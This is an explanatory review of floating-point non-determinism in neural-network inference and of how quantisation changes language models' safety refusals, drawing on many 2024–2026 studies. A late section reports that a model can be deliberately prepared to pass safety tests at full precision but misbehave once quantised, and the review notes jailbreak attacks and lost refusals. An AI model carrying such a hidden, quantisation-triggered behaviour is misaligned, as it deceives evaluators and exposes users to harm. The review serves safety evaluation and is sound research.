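A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ it can hold only even integers. A processor that calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right rounds the first sum back to 2⁵³ and gets 0, but if it subtracts first, it gets 1. The result also depends on precision. Calculated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses these sums to argue that a network on a real machine is a different mathematical object from the network on paper.

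The chip's circuits fix part of the order in which numbers are added. NVIDIA's processors multiply matrices in circuits called tensor cores. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how the A100's tensor cores add eight products to a running total in one operation. The circuit lines up the nine numbers with the largest, drops any bits that fall outside a 26-bit window and adds the rest as integers. Other generations of chip group the products differently, so they drop different bits.

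Software sets the rest of the order, which can depend on the *batch size*, the number of requests the server processes together. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains a common technique called split-K. With a small batch, parts of the chip would otherwise sit idle, so the program cuts each long sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and combines the subtotals. The program might add 4,096 products straight through in a large batch but as four subtotals of 1,024 in a small one, and the two totals can differ slightly.

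Compilers and libraries may also change the arithmetic, by carrying out a step at a higher precision than the programmer asked for or by approximating an exponential differently. Cankaya found that major library updates changed a model's internal activations by 1% to 5%. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found that different routines in the machine-learning library PyTorch gave different outputs for the same layer of an image network.

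### Identical prompts, different answers

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a study of why identical prompts give different answers. Its researchers sent a language model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the program always picks the highest-scoring token. According to Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, the model produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with one token and eight with another.

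The study, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, attributes the differences mostly to changes in load. As other people's requests arrive and finish, the batch size changes, which changes the order of the sums. Engineers had often blamed parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order.

Cankaya's tests support this explanation. Repeated runs gave identical bits, even on different physical chips, when the chip type, software versions, number format and batch size stayed the same. The text of the other requests in the batch made no difference. Some quantised models were exceptions. Qwen 3 8B's results changed from run to run with one routine for GPTQ weights, because threads added to a shared total in whatever order they finished. A different GPTQ routine gave repeatable results.

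Batch size can also change the outcome of a safety test. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested three small models at batch sizes from 1 to 32, again at temperature 0. According to an automatic grader, 0.51% of the safety verdicts changed with batch size. Kadadekar then read 63 apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Many of the others were refusals that differed only in wording. In a larger, automatically graded test of 15 models, the rate ranged from 0 to 2.39%.

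Kadadekar also reran 55 of the apparent changes on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. In its standard mode, 22 verdicts changed, but none changed in a mode that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size.

A rate of 0.16% is small, and Kadadekar reports much larger effects from quantisation. But even this rate limits how precisely evaluators can compare two models. If a quantised model's verdicts differ from its parent's on two prompts in 1,000, the parent's own verdicts might change almost as often in a different batch.

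### A precision mismatch at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that had degraded Claude's answers since August. One of them arose from a mismatch in numerical precision.

Anthropic's models compute the probability of each possible next token in BF16. Google's TPU chips, which run some copies of Claude, work natively in 32 bits, and their compiler may by default raise the precision of some steps to save time. As a result, steps that should have identified the same token as most likely sometimes identified different ones, and the program dropped the most likely token.

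For example, suppose a program keeps only tokens whose probability is at least that of the most likely token, which is 0.4013 in 32 bits. In BF16 the same probability is 0.4004. If the program compares the BF16 copy with the 32-bit value, it rejects the most likely token.

Anthropic had noticed the missing token in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. With some batch sizes and model set-ups, a fast, approximate routine for finding the most likely tokens could pick entirely wrong ones. Switching on debugging tools could also change its results. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the change on 4 September, then did the same for two other models that might have been affected. It replaced the approximate routine with an exact one and moved more steps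 to 32 bits.

Anthropic doesn't say how many requests this fault affected. Its evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The fault was in the code that picks a token from the network's scores, so an error bound on the network wouldn't have prevented it. Such code can discard the highest-scoring token however large its lead. The margin rule therefore guarantees the choice of token only if the certificate also covers this code.

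### Bounds for the ideal network and the deployed one

Szász and colleagues call an analysis *theoretically sound* if it always bounds the exact network, F, and *practically sound* if it bounds every output that the deployed network can produce. They prove that the first doesn't guarantee the second, using nothing more complicated than a sum of constants. An interval analyser adds the constants in some order. Whenever it has to round, it moves the lower end of the interval down and the upper end up. Their propositions are:

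- Whatever order the analyser uses, its interval contains the exact sum.
- If the analyser uses the order that gives the smallest floating-point result, the lower end of its interval is safe for every other order too. The same is true of the largest result and the upper end.
- If the device may add in any order, there are constants and an analyser order for which the interval leaves out a result that the device can produce.
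- Adding the constants from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, doesn't always give the smallest result, so neither rule is a safe way to choose the analyser's order.

In the sum with 2⁵³, an analyser that calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 never rounds, so it proves that the output is exactly 1, but a device that adds the 1 before subtracting outputs 0. If the analyser follows the device's order, it encloses 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and its final interval of [0, 2] contains both results.

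Szász and colleagues prove the first three propositions for a form of affine arithmetic as well, and suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. They also show that someone can deliberately build a network that behaves differently on different machines, and that none of the verifiers they tested reliably detects this.

Engineers don't need to search for the worst order if they use a bound that holds for every order. The worst-case rounding bound used earlier for a controller's sum of 500 products does this. For the sum with 2⁵³, the bound is about 6, so the output must lie in the wide interval between −5 and 7, whatever the order. For the controller, the bound was only 0.0003, and some controllers have enough margin for that.

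The allowance is harder to accommodate in a transformer, because later layers can magnify it. Tensor cores also need a larger allowance, since they drop bits instead of rounding to the nearest value. *TAO* (2025) combines worst-case bounds with measured error levels to decide whether to accept a result calculated on another machine. The measured levels make the check more sensitive, but they don't prove anything about untested inputs.

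### Making inference reproducible

Szász and colleagues point out that interval analysis is practically sound if the device always adds in one known order and the analysis exactly matches that order and the device's precision and rounding. Developers of serving software have been working towards a fixed order for other reasons, such as easier debugging and more stable training.

Thinking Machines released *batch-invariant kernels*, routines that add up each token's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. vLLM and SGLang, a similar program, now offer modes that use this approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the overhead of SGLang's mode as 34%, compared with 61.5% for the Thinking Machines version.

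The slowdown can affect every user of a server. Gond and colleagues measured a total of 931 tokens per second across 11 simultaneous requests in SGLang's normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible answer, the total fell to 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the fast kernels, recomputes them in groups of a fixed size and discards any that don't match. This mainly slows the requests that need reproducible answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead.

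Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in chunks or reuse stored results from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, changed these conditions and checked whether the scores for the next token stayed bit-for-bit identical. The table gives the number of identical results in 784 comparisons. FlashAttention 3 and Triton are two ways of running the attention step.

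| Serving program and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

Most of these modes appeared fully reproducible on Llama, but all four failed on Gemma. Qin and colleagues' own program, Vosti, chooses its kernels in advance and reuses stored results only when the preceding tokens are exactly the same. They used automated provers to show that Vosti's scores don't depend on scheduling, and the scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Vosti generates tokens faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but is slower overall than the default modes.

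The proof covers one model in one fixed configuration, so it doesn't guarantee identical results if the number format, compiler version or chip changes. All three change when a developer moves from a parent model in a data centre to a quantised model on a phone. Reproducible results can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues note that a program that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition of reproducibility.

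Engineers can find out what arithmetic a fixed configuration runs. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces, bit for bit, Qwen 3 4B's calculation on an NVIDIA chip. The program handles one input at a time, whereas range analysis would have to apply the same detailed rules to a whole range of inputs at once.

### Integer arithmetic as a way out

Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative that allows practically sound verification, and cite Aster as an example. Jia and Rinard also recommend quantised networks. Integer addition is exact, so the order in which terms are added doesn't affect the total. This remains true if the total wraps round, but not if it saturates. In the earlier 8-bit example, where saturation turned 100 + 50 − 60 into 67, subtracting first would have given the correct answer, 90.

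The suggestion works for Aster's controllers. Aster specifies every word length and how to handle overflow, so its error bound holds on any chip that follows the specification.

Language models can also run entirely in integer arithmetic. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) presents tritify, a program that runs the whole network in integers, including the non-linear steps. Run this way, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 494 million parameters, produced identical scores on an Apple chip and an AMD chip with different instruction sets. On a test of 512 tokens, its top choice matched the floating-point version's 509 times, and the three differences were near-ties. The largest change in any score was 0.21, but this was measured on one test and doesn't replace a proved error bound.

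tritify doesn't make the model smaller or faster than a good floating-point version. Its weights take about 20 bits each, so the model is a quarter larger than the 16-bit original. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) describes a more compact integer-only version of Llama 3.1 8B, with a perplexity of 7.58 compared with 7.55 for the 16-bit model.

Integer arithmetic doesn't remove every effect of batching either. tritify sets one scale for each table of activations, based on the largest value in it, and the table can include other users' requests. On an 8-bit grid where the largest value is 5, the steps are about 0.039, and a value of 1 becomes 0.984. If another request in the batch contains a 10, the steps double and the same value becomes 1.024. One user's text can therefore change another user's result, which didn't happen in Cankaya's floating-point tests.

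Karim found a related effect when processing the same tokens all at once and then one at a time. The integer version's scores changed, although its top choices didn't, while the floating-point version's scores stayed exactly the same. Giving each token its own scale solves this. Karim says Barry's program DetLLM does this and produces identical results for a small model on processors from AMD, Intel, Apple and NVIDIA.

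Most of this doesn't apply to the 4-bit language models that people commonly download, because they don't add in integers. *Faster Inference of LLMs using FP8 on the Intel Gaudi* (2025) explains that when only the weights are quantised, the chip expands them to a higher precision before multiplying. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), the Marlin and Machete kernels convert 4-bit integers to 16-bit floating point, and QServe multiplies weights and activations as 8-bit integers but leaves attention in 16-bit floating point. The same paper reports that NVIDIA's H100 chip has no tensor-core support for 4-bit integers, although the older A100 did. The order of addition can still change the answer in such models, even though their weights are integers.

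## Safety tests of quantised language models

Nobody can yet prove a useful bound on how much a quantised language model's behaviour differs from the original's, so evaluators have to run safety tests on both versions and compare the results. The results barely differ in many of these comparisons, but in others the quantised model helps with requests that the original refused, sometimes with no drop in scores on ordinary tests of ability.

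### Results that hardly change

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for a model with 501 billion parameters, much larger than the models that outside researchers usually test. The 16-bit version refused harmful requests, or steered the conversation away from them, 88.9% of the time, compared with 89.7% for an 8-bit floating-point version and 88.5% for an NVFP4 version. The share of harmless requests answered also stayed level, at 81.5%, 81.6% and 82.1% respectively.

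*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in small models. It tested each model on 313 forbidden requests at 16, 8 and 4 bits. A grading model scored how harmful each reply was, and a program recognised refusals by their opening words.

| Model | Harmful replies at 16, 8 and 4 bits | Refusals at 16, 8 and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2%, 0.3%, 2.2% | 95.8%, 95.8%, 96.2% |
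| Qwen3 8B | 6.7%, 7.3%, 5.4% | 75.4%, 76.0%, 78.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.8%, 3.8%, 4.8% | 70.6%, 72.5%, 72.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20.4%, 20.1%, 18.8% | 38.3%, 35.1%, 40.3% |

At 4 bits, the share of harmful replies stayed the same or fell in all four models. But a test with 313 requests could, by chance, miss a rise of about three percentage points in a rate near 5%.

Prosvirnin and colleagues also examined which words each layer of the models was closest to producing just before each reply began. They counted words about danger or refusal and words about willingness to help. In Qwen3 4B, the danger words separated forbidden requests from harmless ones almost as well at 4 bits as at 16. But the chance that a forbidden request produced more words about willingness than a harmless one rose from 49.7% at 16 bits to 54.5% at 4 bits. They interpret this as a shrinking safety margin that doesn't yet affect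 the replies. The measure is indirect, because polite refusals also contain helpful-sounding words.

Results at 8 bits are the most consistent. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested models in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. Refusal rates, as scored by a grading model, changed by at most 2.6 percentage points at 8 bits, 1.8 at 6 bits, and 2.7 both at 5 bits and in one 4-bit type, Q4_K_M. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions and judged the 8-bit GPTQ versions broadly safe to use.

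*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that quantised Qwen2.5 models were slightly better than the unquantised versions at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The best result came from AWQ, a quantisation method that protects the weights that multiply the largest activations, which reduced the success rate of attacks by 15.9%. The benefit was greatest against attacks that use the model's gradients, which show how each change to the prompt affects the output.

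An attacker tunes that kind of prompt to one exact set of weights, so rounding the weights may make it less effective. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) describes earlier research that fits this explanation. Quantised models resisted attacks built for another model better than the original models did, but were more vulnerable to attacks aimed directly at them. Better resistance to attacks built for another model gives little protection once attackers have the quantised model.

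*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) compares six small models at full precision and 4 bits. At 4 bits, resistance to jailbreaks rose in two models, stayed the same in three and fell in one. Every score is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that each model was tested on as few as ten prompts, so each change may reflect a single reply.

### Refusal can fall while quality holds

Developers often check a quantised model's general quality first and test its safety later, if at all. Kadadekar investigated whether good quality scores could justify skipping the safety tests.

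The study covers six models from four families, in 51 combinations of model and number format. These include up to seven GGUF precision levels for each model, along with five AWQ and six GPTQ versions at 4 bits. Kadadekar ran each combination on 735 quality prompts, on tasks such as summarising, coding and answering questions, and on 468 safety prompts, which tested refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. Kadadekar then compared each quantised version with the 16-bit model or, where that wasn't available, with the most precise version available.

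In nine combinations, quality improved or fell by no more than 2 percentage points while refusal fell by at least 10. These nine include seven of the study's 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. The quality score in the table is BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a reply with a reference answer by meaning.

| Model | Format | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
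| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A developer who looked only at quality would probably have approved all nine. Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, making 36 pairs. In every pair, the two measures moved in the same direction in some models and in opposite directions in others, so developers could not use a general relationship between quality and safety to infer how safety had changed.

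Differences in software may account for part of the largest drops. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in one program and used different software for the AWQ and GPTQ versions, and it isn't clear which program produced the 16-bit baselines. If two programs wrap the user's prompt in different text, that alone can change how often a model refuses. On the grading model's labels, the 4-bit GGUF versions (Q4_K_M) changed by at most 2.7 points, while the AWQ and GPTQ versions changed by up to 56.8 and 51.4 points. The small Llama model's quality score also rose by more than eight points, which rounding alone is unlikely to cause.

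Another reason to be less certain of the 3-bit Llama result is that it depends on the measure used. This version lost 13.6 points on the table's direct measure of refusal, but by the grading model's labels, no 3-bit version changed by more than 8.2 points, which is below the threshold of 10.

None of the models has more than about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones. All the tests were single questions in English, and language models graded the replies. A second grader, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled 11,470 of the replies and agreed with the first on 89.9%. Kadadekar reports that all nine combinations stayed in the same category under Claude's labels, but no person checked the labels.

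Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign inside the models. Earlier researchers had linked a direction in a model's activations to refusal, but this direction was almost the same in every quantised version tested, including those whose refusal rates collapsed. The wording of the replies was more informative, because versions that refused less often also tended to lose their standard opening phrases and to make their remaining refusals longer and more varied. An index of such changes flagged all nine combinations and one borderline case, and put 23 of the 45 quantised versions in a low-risk group. Kadadekar tuned the index on the same 45 versions, so it may work less well on others.

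Twagirayezu and Mitra provide a cleaner comparison, because they loaded every version the same way and changed only the number format. They gave each model 450 harmful medical requests. Qwen2.5 7B had the steadiest accuracy of the five models, losing less than 2% of its score on each of three multiple-choice tests at 4 bits. Yet its refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, or about 30 fewer refusals. That drop is only just larger than chance would explain if the two versions had answered separate samples.

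Twagirayezu and Mitra also report that the same model's score on emergency cases fell by 26.8%. They treat this result as preliminary because there were only 19 such cases and each model graded its own answers.

Evidence from other comparisons is mixed. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every quantisation method it tested weakened safety. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Mistral models with human evaluators and automated tests, and found that no single method was safest at 4 bits. Al Hakim and colleagues tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and found that it deteriorated more outside English. A developer who tests a quantised model only in English may therefore miss the largest losses of safety.

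### An 11-point rise on 300 prompts

Agnihotri and colleagues, whose attack strings worked only on quantised models, also ran ordinary benchmarks on Qwen3 4B. On multiple-choice tests, scores for ethics and bias fell about as much as those for general knowledge. A difference appeared when the model wrote its own replies, which another language model graded.

| What the model did | 16 bits | 8 bits | AWQ | Plain 4 bits |
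|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed explicit instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Dealt successfully with ordinary user requests | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
| Complied with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Complied with other unsafe requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |

At 4 bits, compliance with requests to deceive rose by 11 points, while instruction-following fell by one point. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that quantisation can weaken safeguards without making the model incoherent.

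Each percentage comes from 300 prompts, so the 11-point rise is a difference of 33 replies. If the two samples were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from about 3 to 19 points. The rise is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. It is also the largest of the 12 changes in the table, and the largest of many changes tends to exaggerate the true effect. After a standard correction for 12 comparisons, the rise falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

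The other changes are harder to interpret. The 4.3-point rise in compliance with other unsafe requests could easily be due to chance. The result for instruction-following is compatible with anything from a fall of seven points to a rise of five, so it doesn't show that this ability held steady. Success on ordinary requests fell by 8.3 points, which suggests that the damage wasn't limited to safeguards.

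The two versions answered the same kinds of prompts, and comparing their replies prompt by prompt would usually be more precise than comparing averages. That requires counting how many replies changed in each direction, which can't be worked out from the averages.

Prosvirnin and colleagues tested the same model with different requests and a different 4-bit format, and found that its refusal rate rose slightly at 4 bits. Agnihotri and colleagues also put five worked examples before each request, because this made the replies more coherent. Both results may be right for their own conditions, so evaluators can't transfer a finding about "Qwen3 4B at 4 bits" without knowing which 4-bit version and which prompts produced it.

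### How evaluators recognise a refusal

The smaller Qwen3 1.7B seemed to lose far more. Agnihotri and colleagues report that it complied with 77.6% of unsafe requests at 4 bits, up from 56.7%. But the share of replies stuck in repetitive loops also rose, from 3% to 42%. When the user asked for an insult, the model rambled about "insinuations" and never produced one. The grader may have counted many such replies as compliance because they contained no refusal, even though they were useless.

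Counting refusal phrases can also miss safe responses. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, and their program found no refusals. The model typically warned that the request was illegal and offered a safe alternative, but the program didn't recognise this wording. Kadadekar found a gap of 65 percentage points between phrase-matching and a grading model on a single version of Mistral 7B.

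*When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) describes how counting refusal phrases can distort a comparison between two versions of a model. The experiments compressed the model's working memory by discarding most of its tokens, not by using fewer bits. Phrase counts suggested a large loss of refusals, while trained classifiers found almost none. The model apparently still refused, but in softer words. If quantisation changes a model's phrasing in the same way, a phrase count will show a safety failure that didn't happen.

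### Flips that averages hide

Even with perfect grading, an average score can stay about the same while many individual results change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains how this happens on multiple-choice tests. Models usually prefer their correct answers to the alternatives by a larger margin than their wrong ones, so quantisation changes a smaller share of the correct answers. It changes a larger share of the wrong answers, and some of those become right, which helps offset the correct answers that become wrong.

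Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. Quantisation changes 5% of the right answers, so 35 become wrong. It also changes 90 of the 300 wrong answers (30%), and 35 of those become right. Accuracy stays at 70%, but 70 answers have flipped, 35 in each direction.

The same thing happens with refusals. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) studied the cache where a language model stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. This cache takes up much of the memory in long conversations, so developers often store it with fewer bits. Xu and colleagues left the weights at 16 bits, rounded only the cache, and compared each model's replies to the same harmful requests, 520 from the AdvBench benchmark and 320 from HarmBench.

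Their main measure is the share of original refusals that turned into compliance. This counts flips in only one direction, but their percentages are precise enough to work out the number in the other direction.

| Model and cache | Requests | Refused at 16 bits | Refused after rounding | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 520 | 328 | 322 | 50 | 44 |
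| Mixtral 8x7B, 4 bits | 520 | 378 | 378 | 40 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3 bits | 320 | 209 | 245 | 25 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4 bits | 520 | 515 | 52 | 465 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, 4 bits | 520 | 514 | 515 | 1 | 2 |

Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, yet 94 of its 520 verdicts changed. Mixtral's rate didn't change, although the model complied with 40 requests that it had refused before.

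Xu and colleagues measure lost refusals as a share of the model's original refusals and as a share of all requests, but they confuse the two measures in their results tables. Mistral's 50 lost refusals are 15.2% of its 328 original refusals and 9.6% of all 520 requests, but the tables give 15.2% in both columns. The figures in the text are shares of the original refusals and are correct.

The Llama result shows that a rise in refusals isn't necessarily an improvement, since the model also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With a 3-bit cache, it refused 36 more of the harmful requests overall but complied with 25 that it had previously refused. On a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, its refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 30.4%.

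A quantised model can lose refusals without changing its overall refusal rate if it refuses an equal number of requests that its parent answered. The number of requests the parent answered therefore limits how many lost refusals an unchanged rate can conceal. At 16 bits, Qwen2.5 72B complied with only six of the 520 requests, so its limit is six, whereas Mistral complied with 192. Reflection AI's figures of 88.9% and 88.5% rule out a general collapse, but in principle up to 11.5% of all harmful requests could have changed from refusal or redirection to compliance. Counting the responses that changed in each direction would show how many did.

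Some of the flips will be errors by the classifier that labelled the replies. Two people independently labelled 200 of the replies, and the classifier agreed with their final labels on 94%. Xu and colleagues report that using the human labels changed the share of lost refusals by at most two percentage points. However, 200 replies across four models is a small sample for checking figures this precise.

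Other flips come from changes in the server's batch size or software, as in Kadadekar's tests of batching. Blagojevich and Sunderland allowed for this in two decision-making models, using a method described in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026). They first measured how many answers changed when they restarted the program or altered the batch without changing the model. They then attributed only the flips beyond that number to quantisation.

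The cache experiments also weaken the case for treating 8 bits as safe in general. When Xu and colleagues simulated an 8-bit integer cache, Qwen2.5 7B lost 0.2% of its refusals. In the serving program vLLM, it lost 7.1% with one 8-bit floating-point cache format and 30.3% with another, which uses more of its bits for the exponent and leaves only two for the digits after the point. The three caches have very different rounding errors even though they all use 8 bits per number.

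### Repairing a quantised model

Developers can reduce the damage by keeping the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. Al Hakim and colleagues give each weight θ a safety score,

score(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β × I_gen(θ)

where I_safe measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the model's performance on safety examples, and I_gen measures the same for ordinary conversation. The number β sets the balance between the two. They add a similar score for fairness, keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and reduce the rest to 4.

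Xu and colleagues worked out why refusals are so fragile, then repaired the cache in a similar way. When a whole layer shares one scale, outliers leave only a few grid steps for channels (positions in the vectors) with small values. If refusal depends on such channels, the model can lose it but keep most of its other abilities. The repair gives each group of 64 channels its own scale, which restores the finer steps.

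The best repair varies between models. With a 2-bit cache, Gemma 2 9B lost 91.8% of its refusals, and using separate scales reduced this loss to 2.7%. The same repair reduced the loss for Qwen2.5 7B with a 4-bit cache only from 90.3% to 88.2%. Keeping the cache of Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits cut the loss to 1.9% but used 7% more cache memory. For Mistral 7B, the best repair reduced the loss only from 15.2% to 7.3%. Xu and colleagues developed a test that uses about 35 minutes of processor time to choose a repair for each model.

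Another approach changes the quantised weights. *Q-resafe* adjusts only the weights that matter most for safety, using the parent's behaviour as a guide. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) transforms the model before rounding and aims to preserve its safety training when both weights and activations have 4 bits. *Q-realign* (2026) builds the repair into the quantisation step. It keeps the activations for harmless prompts close to the parent's and pushes those for malicious prompts away from the region that harmless prompts occupy, to make the two kinds of prompt easier to tell apart.

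Repairing a quantised model by keeping more bits brings it closer to its parent, which improves both the error bound and safety. *Q-realign*, by contrast, is designed to move the model away from its parent on exactly the prompts that a safety evaluation uses. The repaired model may be safer than the parent, but the parent's results on those prompts don't carry over, so the developer has to evaluate it as a new model.

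### Models prepared to fail after quantisation

The comparisons so far involve accidental damage. Kadadekar, discussing work by Egashira and colleagues, notes that someone can also deliberately prepare a model that passes its safety tests at full precision but misbehaves once a user quantises it. A sound worst-case analysis would cover every prompt, so whatever the preparer intended, it could not certify a small difference between the full-precision and quantised versions if they behaved very differently on even one prompt.

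Tests on a sample of prompts give weaker protection, even when evaluators run them on the quantised model. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral Small 24B kept all 510 refusals on AdvBench. If those requests were a random sample, evaluators could be 95% confident that the model would lose fewer than 1% of its refusals on similar requests. That confidence doesn't extend to a request the preparer chose because no public benchmark contains anything like it.

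## Which version developers test and what rules ask

Some developers now run their safety evaluations on the version that users receive, so they don't need to ask whether the results carry over from another version. Others publish safety results without stating the precision of the model they tested. If a model can be downloaded, anyone can also make a new version of it after testing.

### What developers say about the version they tested

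OpenAI released its gpt-oss models already quantised. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the later stages of training used the MXFP4 number format for the weights of the models' "experts", which hold more than 90% of the parameters. Experts are alternative blocks, and a model uses only a few of them for each token. The card gives detailed safety results, such as that 69.2% of the larger model's replies were safe on a deliberately hard set of requests about non-violent crime, but it doesn't give the number format used in those tests. The larger model's download page, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, states that all the evaluations used the same MXFP4 quantisation.

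People who run gpt-oss in MXFP4 therefore have the weights that OpenAI tested, and there is no 16-bit parent whose results must carry over. Expanding the weights to BF16 doesn't change them, because BF16 can represent MXFP4 values of any ordinary size exactly. OpenAI also trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biological and cyber tasks, to find out what an attacker could achieve. The card doesn't give the number format of those copies, and the statement about "all" evaluations may not include them.

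Moonshot AI took a similar approach with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. According to *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, quantising such models often reduces their performance substantially because they generate so much text. The company therefore simulated the rounding during the later stages of training, using 4-bit integers for the expert weights, and reports all its benchmark results at that precision. Those results are useful evidence about the shipped model's abilities, but they don't establish which version any safety tests used. The version matters because refusals can fall while quality holds, as Kadadekar found.

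Meta's *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (October 2024) makes a broader claim, that the quantised versions of two small Llama 3.2 models meet the same quality and safety requirements as the originals. It doesn't name the safety tests or give their results. Meta's developer documentation, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, adds that the quantised models have "the same levels of trust and safety" as other Llama models because Meta trained and evaluated them with its own data and frameworks.

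That reason fits the first of Meta's two quantisation methods better than the second. In the first, Meta started from a 16-bit copy that had already learned to follow instructions, trained it further with simulated rounding, and then trained it to prefer better replies, so this version had safety-relevant training of its own. In the second, called SpinQuant, Meta rotated and rounded a finished model, using the small WikiText dataset to choose the rotations. Training data can't explain why that version would stay safe after rounding, so the claim depends on evaluations that the announcement doesn't describe.

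Practice in 2026 is just as varied. Google DeepMind's report on Gemma 4 doesn't state which version its evaluators tested, whereas Reflection AI gives separate refusal rates for three formats of its Beam model. Reflection AI's disclosure is the most useful of the five because readers can look up the rate for the format they plan to run instead of relying on a general assurance.

### Copies made after release

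A developer's statement about precision covers only the files the developer tested. In September 2025, the download page for gpt-oss-120b listed 54 quantised models and 62 fine-tuned models derived from it. Chip makers and hosting companies also produce quantised copies, as NVIDIA did with Gemma 4.

Baseten's *Kimi K2 Thinking at 140+ TPS on NVIDIA Blackwell* describes one of these conversions. Moonshot AI chose 4-bit integers to suit NVIDIA's older Hopper chips, because export restrictions keep the newer Blackwell chips out of China. Baseten wanted to use Blackwell, so it converted the weights to NVFP4, which also uses 4 bits but represents a different set of values. Suppose the largest weight in a block is the integer 7, and the conversion scales it to 6, the largest NVFP4 value. A weight of 6 in the same block scales to 5.14, which also rounds to 6, so both weights are read back as 7.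 Baseten's customers therefore run a model whose weights differ from the ones behind Moonshot AI's published results.

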